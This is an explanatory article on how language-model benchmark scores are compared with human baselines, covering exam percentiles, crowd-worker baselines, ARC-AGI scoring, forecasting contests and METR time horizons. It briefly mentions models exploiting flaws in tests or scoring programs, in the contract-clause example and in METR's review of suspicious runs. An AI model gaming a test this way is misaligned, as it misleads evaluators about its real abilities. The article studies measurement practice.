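# Comparing language models with people to interpret benchmark scores

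## What is claimed when a model's score is compared with a person's

Developers and journalists often explain how good an AI system is by comparing its test results with people's. They might say it performs "above the expert average", at "human level" or in "the 90th percentile". Most of these systems are large language models, such as the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, which are computer programs that produce text. Developers train them first to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of documents, and then to follow instructions and answer questions.

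The same model will attempt an algebra problem or a question about contract law, so its developers and users need a way to find out how good the answers are. Most often they use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI systems. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, puts the number of benchmarks in the thousands. MMLU, one of the most popular, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, from mathematics to US foreign policy.

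A benchmark run usually ends in a percentage, which is hard to interpret on its own. For example, a model might score 83% on SimpleBench, a test of common-sense reasoning with many trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each model answers 213 six-option questions five times, and its score is the average. Blind guessing would yield about 17%, so the model is doing better than guessing, but a reader can conclude little else. The score is poor if the questions are easy, brilliant if they are very hard, and may be close to the best anyone could get if the answer key contains mistakes.

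A human baseline is the result of a particular group of people on a benchmark's tasks, reported beside the model scores as a point of reference. For SimpleBench, the group was nine people, who averaged 83.7%. From this, the reader knows that ordinary people get most of these questions right, and that a model scoring 83% does about as well as those nine did. Other baselines are produced under quite different conditions. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build other AI agents, two people worked on each task with a soft limit of four hours and could use an AI coding assistant, so the "human" result comes from people who had access to a language model.

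### Three forms of comparison

The simplest comparison is a human row on a leaderboard, the public table that ranks models by score. In late 2025, the table on SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* listed the human baseline first, at 83.7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview second, at 76.4%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a summary by a browser company, shows models above the human baseline on September 8, 2026, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%.

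Some publishers express a model's score as a percentage of the human score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, plots the best model of each year this way, so 105% means a result 5% better than the human baseline. Fable 5.1 would score about 103% on SimpleBench by this measure. Developers make similar comparisons when they announce products. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published an assessment by the ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. The foundation said the model had surpassed the human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of the test's levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

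A second form ranks the model among people who sat an exam. The best-known example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which lists GPT-4's results on more than thirty academic and professional tests. OpenAI took exams from public materials, imitated the real conditions and scoring, and then looked up what share of human candidates would have scored lower than the model.

| Exam | GPT-4's score | Estimated percentile among test-takers |
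|---|---|---|
| Graduate Record Examination, verbal | 169 of 170 | about 99th |
| Uniform Bar Examination (for US lawyers) | 298 of 400 | about 90th |
| Advanced Placement Biology | 5 of 5 | 85th to 100th |
| Graduate Record Examination, writing | 4 of 6 | about 54th |
| Advanced Placement English Literature | 2 of 5 | 8th to 22nd |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating of 392 | below 5th |

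The bar result drew the most attention, and other researchers later disputed its percentile. The table gives a band instead of a single figure for exams with coarse grades. In Advanced Placement Biology, for example, 15% of candidates get the top grade, so a model with that grade could be anywhere in the top 15%. A percentile also depends on who else took the exam. The verbal exam draws people who want to go to graduate school, while the Advanced Placement exams draw secondary-school pupils, so a 90th percentile on one may be worth more or less than on the other. OpenAI described the results as "human-level performance" on most of these exams.

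Psychologists have added a third form by giving models the tests they use on people. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), six models each took five emotional intelligence tests ten times. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker picks what Alfonso most likely feels: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The models averaged 81%, against a human average of 56%. The human figure came from the studies in which the tests' makers first tried them out, on samples such as 200 undergraduates in Australia or 180 workers from an online marketplace for small jobs. Other psychological tests, such as personality questionnaires, have no right answers. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) points to studies that gave models these questionnaires, including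 some for narcissism and psychopathy.

### Why anyone compares

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, criticise how researchers usually make these comparisons but want to keep them. One of their reasons is that readers already have a sense of what people can and cannot do. Almost everybody has some idea of what a competent adult would get right, whereas a score of 83% on a set of 213 questions is hard to interpret on its own.

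Comparisons with people also matter for forecasts of automation. An employer or economist who wants to know when software could take over a task needs to know how well it performs relative to the people who do the task now, and the absolute score is not enough to determine that. According to Stanford HAI, the best accuracy on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on an ordinary computer, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3% in 2025, which was within six percentage points of human performance. The gap with people is more useful than the rise in accuracy to someone planning office work.

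Risk assessment also needs human comparisons. Whether a model's knowledge of dangerous biology matters depends partly on whether it exceeds what trained people already know. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models in chemistry and biology, therefore requires developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers without a baseline must explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

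All of these uses require more than the fact that one number is higher than another, and how much more depends on what the comparison is meant to establish.

### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a company builds a benchmark from 200 contract clauses. For each clause, the test-taker chooses which of four options best describes the legal risk. Twenty lawyers from a single large firm take the test and average 74%. A model gets 83%. The company announces that its model beats experts at contract review.

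On the narrowest reading, this is a score claim, meaning that the model did better than certain people on certain items, here these twenty lawyers and these 200 clauses. It requires only that the answer key is right and that the model and the lawyers answered the same questions under the same scoring rule.

Few people outside the firm care about those twenty lawyers in particular, however, so most readers will take the announcement to be about lawyers and contracts in general. That is a population claim, meaning that the result would hold for a wider group of people and for other items of the same kind. It adds the assumption that the people and items tested are fair samples of those larger groups. The error due to chance can be estimated. If the 200 clauses were a random draw from all clauses of this sort, the usual 95% margin of error on the model's score would be 1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 /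 200), or about five percentage points either way. If the scores of individual lawyers varied with a standard deviation of ten points, the margin on the average of twenty lawyers would be between four and five points. A nine-point lead would probably be too large for chance to explain. But these formulas apply to random samples, and neither the lawyers nor the clauses were chosen at random. The firm's lawyers may work mostly on mergers and rarely see a lease, and the company may have favored clauses with clear answers.

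The announcement can also mean that the model is good at reading contracts for risk. This is the ability claim: the model has the ability the test measures in people, to a matching degree. For the claim to be true, the model must reach right answers through the same ability as lawyers, or one close enough to deserve the name. A lawyer who scores 83% has presumably worked out what each clause commits the parties to. The model may have done so too, but it may instead have seen the clauses, with commentary, in its training documents, or exploited a flaw in the test, such as the correct option usually being the longest. Its score would then be real, but the ability claim could be false. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024), recalls an AI system that seemed able to recognise skin cancer in photographs but turned out to rely heavily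 on rulers, which appeared more often in pictures of malignant tumours.

A law firm thinking of buying the model is interested in the work claim, that the model can do what people with that score can do outside the test. This claim also assumes that score and job performance go together in models as they do in lawyers. Lawyers who handle single clauses well usually also notice that an annex is missing, ask the client what the deal is for, and remember what the other side conceded last week. The test measures none of these skills, and it hardly needs to when only lawyers take it.

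The four claims do not form a sequence in which each depends on the one before. A model might understand contracts far less well than a lawyer does and still review them well enough to be worth its price. A law firm could find that out without any benchmark, by running the model on last year's contracts and comparing its notes with the partners' notes. A low score also does not refute the ability claim outright, since a model can lose points because of the answer format.

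Published reports tend to mix these claims. OpenAI supported its claim of human-level performance with exam scores and percentiles, but the same abstract called GPT-4 "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios", which comes close to denying the work claim. Schlegel and colleagues write that the models "outperformed humans", a population claim based on a few hundred students, university staff and online workers. They are more careful about ability, concluding that models can generate responses consistent with accurate knowledge about human emotions but leaving open whether a chatbot can truly convey empathy.

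### Why a short test can stand for a broad ability in people

Inferring ability from a score seldom causes such trouble with human test-takers, because of how psychologists build their tests. They call what a test is meant to measure, such as reasoning or extraversion, its construct. Psychologists can't observe extraversion the way they can observe height, so they treat it as a latent trait, an unobserved quantity that explains people's answers to the test's items. Someone high in extraversion will tend to agree both that she is talkative and that she enjoys parties, and the trait explains why the two answers go together.

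Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a test score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of how validity theory applies to machine learning, contrasts two views. One treats validity as a feature of the measuring instrument or its outcomes. The other treats it as a feature of the interpretation, so a test is valid only for drawing a particular conclusion, never in itself. The second view suits the contract example better because the same 200 clauses might support the score claim well but not support the work claim at all.

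Federiakin gives the example of a test that suggests one pupil has lower science literacy than another. Its developers must show that the difference reflects science literacy and not, say, mathematical ability or general intelligence. They must also show that it is not due to chance or to something irrelevant, such as the pupils' demographic background.

Test developers gather much of this evidence before a test goes into use. Sühr and colleagues describe the steps for a personality questionnaire. The developers start from the behaviour they want to describe and propose a small number of traits behind it, in this case five. They write items that should reflect those traits in a particular population, here English-speaking adults between 18 and 89. A sample of these people answers the items, and the developers use a statistical method called factor analysis to estimate how closely each item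 follows each trait. They then revise the items and repeat the process, usually setting some answers aside so that the choice of items does not merely fit the quirks of one sample. They use the scores to describe individuals and predict their behaviour only after completing these steps.

We can infer a lot about a person from a few dozen answers because the test-makers have checked, in people like those who will take the test, that the answers correlate with one another and what else they correlate with. The check covers only that population. The SAT, an American college admission test for older adolescents, would be of little use with young children. When psychologists use a questionnaire with a new group, they test again whether it works the same way there, a property called measurement invariance.

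Most benchmarks are built differently. In Federiakin's reading, their makers try to represent a skill by asking a very large number of questions, which is practical because a model does not tire. A very long test makes random error tiny, but it cannot guarantee coverage. A skill like mathematical reasoning applies in endlessly many situations, and no list of questions can be proven to represent them all.

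Critics of human comparisons worry that a test calibrated on people may not measure the same thing in a model. Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to assume that it does without checking the test on models. They have the same worry about benchmarks, which their makers increasingly describe as measures of "intelligence" or "general reasoning". These critics suspect anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities to a non-human system without sufficient evidence. Others see the opposite danger of anthropocentric bias, in which testers hold models to human standards without justification and so miss abilities the models have.

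## How human baselines are made, and which people they describe

Every human baseline comes from a small study in which someone recruits test-takers, pays them, explains the task, gives them some of the items and turns their answers into one number. Leaderboards usually print only that number, but claims about the score and about the population it describes both depend on the choices made in the study.

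### Crowd-workers and the first "superhuman" scores

Some of the earliest claims that language systems had overtaken people came from reading tests. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where the human scores on those tests came from, focusing on SuperGLUE, a collection of ten English tasks, and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Systems beat the human baseline on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks and on both versions of SQuAD, and the human entry ranked eighth overall on SuperGLUE. Developers had trained these systems specifically for the tasks. ChatGPT, then new, did worse than the people.

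The procedures behind the human figures differed a good deal from task to task:

| Task | The people | Items they answered | How answers became a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | annotators without training in dictionary work | 300 of 1,400 | average of individual scores |
| MultiRC (questions on several sentences) | four native speakers, pay undisclosed | all 166 | majority vote |
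| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | online workers who got at least 65% on 20 trial items, $17 an hour | 500 of 3,000 | majority of five |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) and five other tasks | crowd-workers from the better half of a training round, $23.75 an hour | 100 per task | majority of five |
| SQuAD 1.1 | crowd-workers, $9 an hour | development and test sets | one worker's answer, compared with other workers' answers |

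People and systems were therefore often scored on different sets of questions. A system's BoolQ score covered the whole test set, while the people saw 3% of it. The kind of person behind the human score also varies from row to row of the table. For BoolQ, workers first practised on 30 examples, and only those who did at least as well as the median worker went on to the test used for the baseline. The baseline thus describes the better half of a pool of crowd-workers, not the general public or experts.

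The 2,257 crowd-workers on ReCoRD, a reading task, earned as little as $3.60 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay lowered human scores, and the ReCoRD results are consistent with this, since the best system scored almost five points higher than people. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody gave the same items to similar people at different rates of pay.

### One person, a panel or a committee

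The last column of the table matters more than it may seem to. Suppose five annotators answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right. Three out of five can be right in ten different ways and four out of five in five ways, so the chance is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.942

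The same five people could therefore score 80% or 94.2% on a leaderboard, depending on whether it reports their average or their majority vote. On Word in Context, the human figure was an average of 80%, and the best of the five leading systems scored 77.7%. If the testers had used a five-person vote instead, and people's mistakes had been independent, the human lead would have grown from about two points to more than sixteen, with no change in anyone's individual accuracy.

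In practice, mistakes are seldom independent, because people tend to get the same items wrong. If everybody gets half of the items right and each person has a 60% chance on each of the others, the average is still 80%, but the majority vote scores only 84%. Readers therefore can't reliably infer one person's score from a majority vote unless the testers also publish the individual answers.

SQuAD 1.1 had the opposite problem. Its human baseline used one worker's answer as the prediction and compared it with other workers' answers. Under exact matching, a worker who marked "in 1912" was wrong if the others had marked "1912". Declerck and colleagues think this procedure probably underestimated human performance. Systems beat the human baseline on that version by 8.3 points.

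### How much a small sample can show

BoolQ shows how chance can affect a comparison between people and systems. The human baseline was 89.0% on 100 questions, and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. Using the previous section's formula for a random sample, the human figure has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or about six points either way. The system led by 3.4 points, so a different draw of 100 questions could easily have put the people ahead.

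The testers would have needed answers to about 325 questions to bring the margin down to 3.4 points. Scoring the system on the same 100 questions as the people would have been an easier fix. Hard questions would then have lowered both scores, so the random choice of questions would have affected the difference between them less.

The 89% human score on BoolQ comes from five workers voting. If they erred independently and equally often, each was right only about 74% of the time. On that assumption, the system was far better than a typical worker, but it was unclear whether it was better than five of them voting. The announcement that a machine had beaten "humans" could refer to either comparison.

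### When people disagree with the answer key

A claim about scores also requires a correct answer key. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. A careful reader would be marked wrong. Declerck and colleagues point out that a system may still match the key, without any evidence in the passage, because it can pick up accidental patterns that the training and test items share.

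*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmark labels with people's judgements. The study took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, morality and other people's beliefs, and gave them to 117 people recruited online. Participants rated each answer option from 0 to 100 and stated how confident they were. On average, their judgements matched the official label in 69.7% of cases. Agreement was highest on simple ethical questions, at 88%, and lowest on a test of whether a remark is supportive, at 45%, where chance would give 50%. For example, that test labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." as "unsupportive", but participants gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

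These figures probably overstate the problem for benchmarks in general, because Ying and colleagues chose subjects on which people can reasonably differ and had to convert slider positions into right and wrong answers, which the original tests did not require. It is still a problem for the social-support test, where a model that scored 95% would be far above the human baseline because it agreed with whoever wrote the labels more often than other people do.

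Ying and colleagues propose judging models on such questions against the full spread of human answers, so that a model does well if its answers are divided or uncertain where people's are. They restrict the proposal to tests of whether a system is human-*like*, meaning that its judgements, doubts and mistakes resemble people's. A test of whether it is human-*level* requires only that it be as accurate as people. In mathematics, for example, a proof is right or wrong whatever most people think, so copying human errors would be a fault.

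### Where ARC-AGI's 98% and 100% come from

The ARC-AGI tests are a useful case because their makers advertise them as easy for people and hard for machines. In the first two versions, each task includes a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

For years, the human score used for comparison on ARC-AGI-1 was 98%. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that this figure came from two people who tried the hidden tasks and scored 97% and 98%. Nobody has published how the foundation found them. Larger groups did less well. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a reader's commentary on these figures, cites a study in which 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 76% on the public training tasks and 64% on the public evaluation tasks. In *H-ARC* (2024), about ten online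 participants tried each task, with three attempts each, and 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one of them. *H-ARC* treats this as evidence that human intelligence can in principle handle any ARC task, which is a fair conclusion about people taken together, although no individual scored 98.8%.

The human figure of 100% for ARC-AGI-2 measures something different from the 98% figure. The ARC Prize Foundation invited 407 people to a conference room for 90-minute sessions, paid them $115 to $150 plus $5 for each solved task, and kept a task only if at least two of them had solved it, or part of it, within two attempts. The 100% means only that every task in the final test met this condition, so the figure would have been 100% however hard the tasks were, as long as some passed.

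This condition is mild enough that many tasks most people fail will meet it. If only one person in five could solve a task and ten people tried it, the chance of two or more successes would be about 62%. Using more common measures, Chollet and colleagues found that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when averaged by task.

Even these percentages include tasks outside the hidden set on which the foundation scores the models. The commentary's estimate of the human average on the hidden tasks is 53% or less. On a chart in the technical paper, an average of about 4.8 people had solved each of the 120 hidden tasks, and according to the launch announcement, nine or ten people on average had tried each task. That gives a success rate of 53% if nine people tried each task and 48% if ten did.

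The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The technical paper gives a range of two to ten people per task, so the hidden tasks may have had fewer than nine visitors each, which would raise the success rate. The testers also counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, and participants earned $5 per solution in a fixed 90 minutes, which gave them a reason to skip hard tasks. Some of the recorded failures were probably skipped tasks. On the other hand, the foundation had already removed tasks that fewer than two people solved, so the remaining average makes people look better than they would on the unfiltered tasks.

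Whether a model appears to be ahead of people depends on which human figure it is compared with. When the commentary appeared, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 52.9%, about the estimated human average. In December 2026, the best entry in the foundation's annual contest scored 91.25% on the private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). That system still appears to trail people when it is listed beside a human score of 100%, although it solves far more tasks than the typical tester did.

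### Scoring a model against human play

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games, called environments. Players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, describes a scoring method that incorporates human results, so a model's percentage already compares it with people.

For each level of a game, the foundation lists the people who completed it by the number of actions they needed and takes the median. (With an even number of people, it takes the slower of the middle two.) If that human baseline is *h* actions and the model needs *a*, the model's score for the level is

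S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

A model that needs as many actions as the baseline gets 100% for the level. Because the ratio is squared, a model that needs twice as many gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level gets zero. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system for playing such games, gives this formula for the official scoring program. The foundation's paper prints the square outside the bracket, which would allow scores up to 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.

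The levels of a game are then weighted in proportion to their position, so in a game with five levels the first counts for 1/15 and the last for 5/15. A model that matches the baseline on the first four levels and needs twice as many actions on the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 15, or 75%, for the game. A second cap limits the game score to the finished levels' share of the total weight, so a model that fails only the fifth level can get at most 10/15, or 67%, however few actions it used on the first four. The final result is the average over all games.

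A score of 100% represents an imaginary player who finishes every level at the pace of the median finisher. Most of the people in the testing centre would have scored well below that, because the median covers only those who completed a level, and on many late levels they were a minority. A game entered the test if at least two people, out of about ten, finished all of it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which the foundation made easier than the hidden ones. All ten people who played one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. Across the 25 games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended in a complete solution.

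The ARC Prize Foundation initially used an even harder baseline, the second-best player on each level. It then found that in at least one level, a lucky early choice could determine the minimum number of actions. In 2026 it switched to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. The foundation says the two changes together shifted scores by only half a percentage point.

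### The same model at 70.3% and 100%

When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models scored at most 0.5%. Faisal reports that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with what the foundation calls a provider adapter. The same model scored 70.3% on the foundation's standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, written about the previous model two months earlier, explains the two setups. A game takes many turns, and the program around the model sends it a new request at each one. On the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. With the provider adapter, OpenAI's own software keeps the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Other OpenAI models showed similar gaps:

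| Model | Standard setup | With retained reasoning and condensed history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The 38.3% figure came from OpenAI's own run, which the company published after doing badly on the official one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the response of François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests. He rules out software that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both results.

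The standard setup is useful for comparing models with one another because every developer's model gets the same interface. For comparing models with people, there is a good case for the adapter, because a person playing the game remembers on turn 40 what she was thinking on turn 39, and nobody in the testing centre had to continue from written notes alone. The case for outside tools is weaker. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra with the ability to write and run code, which the model used to build map readers and search programs. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

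According to ARC Prize, the 100% score means that the model beat every level at or above the median human efficiency. The scoring formula is slightly more lenient, since a fast level can earn up to 115% and make up for a slow one, but the model must still have finished every level of every game. Each person tried about nine games, and few if any came close to finishing every level over a comparable set. ARC Prize still does not call the earlier, nearly perfect result proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside them.

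### Which people should count

All these baselines come from convenience samples, meaning people the testers could easily recruit, such as crowd-workers or San Francisco residents who were free for an afternoon. Romero and colleagues note that AI researchers rely on such samples even more than psychologists do, often using graduate students or their own collaborators. The margin of error doesn't measure how well a sample represents other people, so testing a thousand graduate students would give a very precise estimate only for graduate students.

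*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes choosing the people more deliberately. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that can do what people can do mentally. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and would test each with several tasks that developers have not seen. The people would be a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary education (high school in the United States). They would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system.

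The education requirement is a compromise. Burnell and colleagues want to cover the full range of human ability, but they also want the results to be relevant to practical situations, which require knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling. The requirement leaves out many of the world's adults, which makes the human baseline harder for the system to match. Romero and colleagues would instead calibrate their scales to the whole world population.

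The right group for a human baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. Assessments of biological risk need a baseline from trained biologists, and forecasts of automation need one from the people who now hold the jobs. DeepMind's sample suits its intended question, whether a system has the general abilities of an educated adult, but would be a poor choice for the other two purposes.

### What a percentile adds

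Burnell and colleagues suggest reporting results as percentiles. A percentile is more informative than a human average alone because it reflects how much people's scores vary. A ten-point lead over the average could put a model ahead of nearly everyone if scores vary little, but ahead of only slightly more than half of people if they vary widely.

The choice of comparison group can greatly change a model's percentile. Suppose adults average 50 on a test and specialists average 70, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A model that scores 70 is then at about the 98th percentile of adults and the 50th percentile of specialists. The dispute over GPT-4's bar exam percentile was largely about which candidates to compare it with.

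Percentiles also make equal differences in score look unequal. In the same example, a model that improves from 50 to 60 moves from the 50th to the 84th percentile of adults, but improving from 70 to 80 moves it only from the 98th to just below the 100th. A chart of percentiles would show rapid progress followed by a plateau, although the model gained ten points each time.

Estimating high percentiles precisely requires many people. SimpleBench's baseline comes from nine people, so each person accounts for eleven percentile points. Burnell and colleagues describe a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties as one that can match almost anyone in the sample. But if a system beat 99 out of 100 randomly chosen people on some faculty, its true percentile could still be anywhere from about the 95th upwards. Burnell and colleagues also considered the stricter requirement that the system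 equal the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. This requirement would also get harder to meet as the study grew, because the best of 1,000 people will usually be better than the best of 100.

### What developers disclose

A reader can weigh these choices only if the developer describes them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, has 28 criteria, several of them about baselines. Developers should report who the people were, what they scored, how their test differed from the model's, and what was done to get them to perform at their best.

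Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the standard with reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports, which date from spring 2025, before the standard came out, because they were among the most detailed available. For its best-documented test, the o3 report met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least in part. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19. No report gave an example question or full details of how the developers had prompted the model.

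The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader could see that it had improved but not whether it knew more than a trained biologist. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the chart, which showed Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of the experts on three of six tests and possibly level with them on the other three. That result is much more alarming than modest progress over the previous version.

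Their chart has a mismatch of its own, which they disclose. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts had to pick out every correct statement from a list, while Gemini only had to choose one answer. The format makes a large difference. OpenAI used the easier form and found that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's makers ran the harder form, o3 got 44% and o1 got 35%. A model's result on the easy form beside people's result on the hard form is not a score claim at all, since the two sides did not take the same test. (Laboratory studies have a similar problem when people and models get different instructions.)

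STREAM covers only what developers report. A company could describe a poor baseline in full and still meet every criterion, though readers could at least see that the baseline was poor.

### A contest on the same questions

Forecasting contests avoid several of these difficulties. Metaculus, a platform where people predict future events, regularly sets a team of professional forecasters against a team of AI bots. Both sides give probabilities for the same questions before anyone knows the outcome, so the answers cannot have been in a model's training data, and later events determine which answers are correct. In the latest round, ten professionals faced the ten best bots (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

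The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, on a scale where zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The result is no evidence that the professionals are better, but it doesn't prove equality either, because the results varied so much from question to question that a modest real difference could have gone unnoticed. In earlier rounds, the professionals led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, so most of their lead had disappeared before the summer.

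The design gives both sides the same questions, scoring and team size. The ten professionals do not represent people in general, and nobody claims they do. They are a demanding standard, so a near-tie with them is more impressive than a win over the general public would be.

As with the five annotators, it also matters whether the contestants are teams or individuals. In the individual ranking, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the previous round. Adding more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 scored 12 points per question worse than the professionals. A client who can hire one forecaster would therefore draw a different conclusion from Wilson's results than a client who can run the ten best bots and combine their answers.

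## Measuring models by how hard tasks are for people

A human baseline applies only to the items that people answered. As Romero and colleagues point out, the old human score no longer helps when a benchmark becomes too easy for models and developers move to a harder one. Somebody then has to recruit and test people again. An alternative is to rate every task by how hard it is for people and find the point on that scale where a model begins to fail. This might show that a model can usually complete tasks that take an engineer two hours, or answer questions that one person in a hundred can. The result can apply to new tasks if someone can rate them on the same scale.

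The approach assumes that tasks that are harder for people are generally harder for models too. If they aren't, a model may fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard, and no single point on the difficulty scale will describe the model well.

### Timing skilled people

METR, a research non-profit, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from seconds to about 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

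According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are contractors with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, reports that about four people try each task. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. This average suits a scale on which every doubling counts as an equal step. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few successes or no valid times, so it used an expert's value instead.

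METR then runs each model about six times on every task and records whether it succeeds. Reviewers check suspicious runs for signs that the model exploited a flaw in the scoring program. The calculation does not include the model's own working time. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for far less than two hours.

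### From successes to a time horizon

A model usually succeeds less often as tasks get longer. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0 and 1:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here *t* is the task's length, measured by how long it takes a person, and *p* is the model's chance of success. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR chooses α and β to fit the model's successes and failures as closely as possible. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%.

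Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance is about 23%. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, or log-odds of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The task must therefore be 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours, which is about 48 minutes. For someone who needs 80% reliability, the model's horizon is 48 minutes rather than four hours.

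A model can have a 50% horizon of a given length without having an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. All runs by a given model on a given task ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the curve were right and each run independent. The horizon is therefore less useful for predicting whether a model can do a particular job than its precise definition suggests, because a good deal depends on features of the job other than its length.

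### The figures for November 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days (4.3 months) among models released since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the doubling time to about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

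METR needed new tasks because the best models could already complete almost all of the old ones. Only 31 of the 228 older tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured on that set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. When a model succeeds at almost every task, it leaves few failures for estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%.

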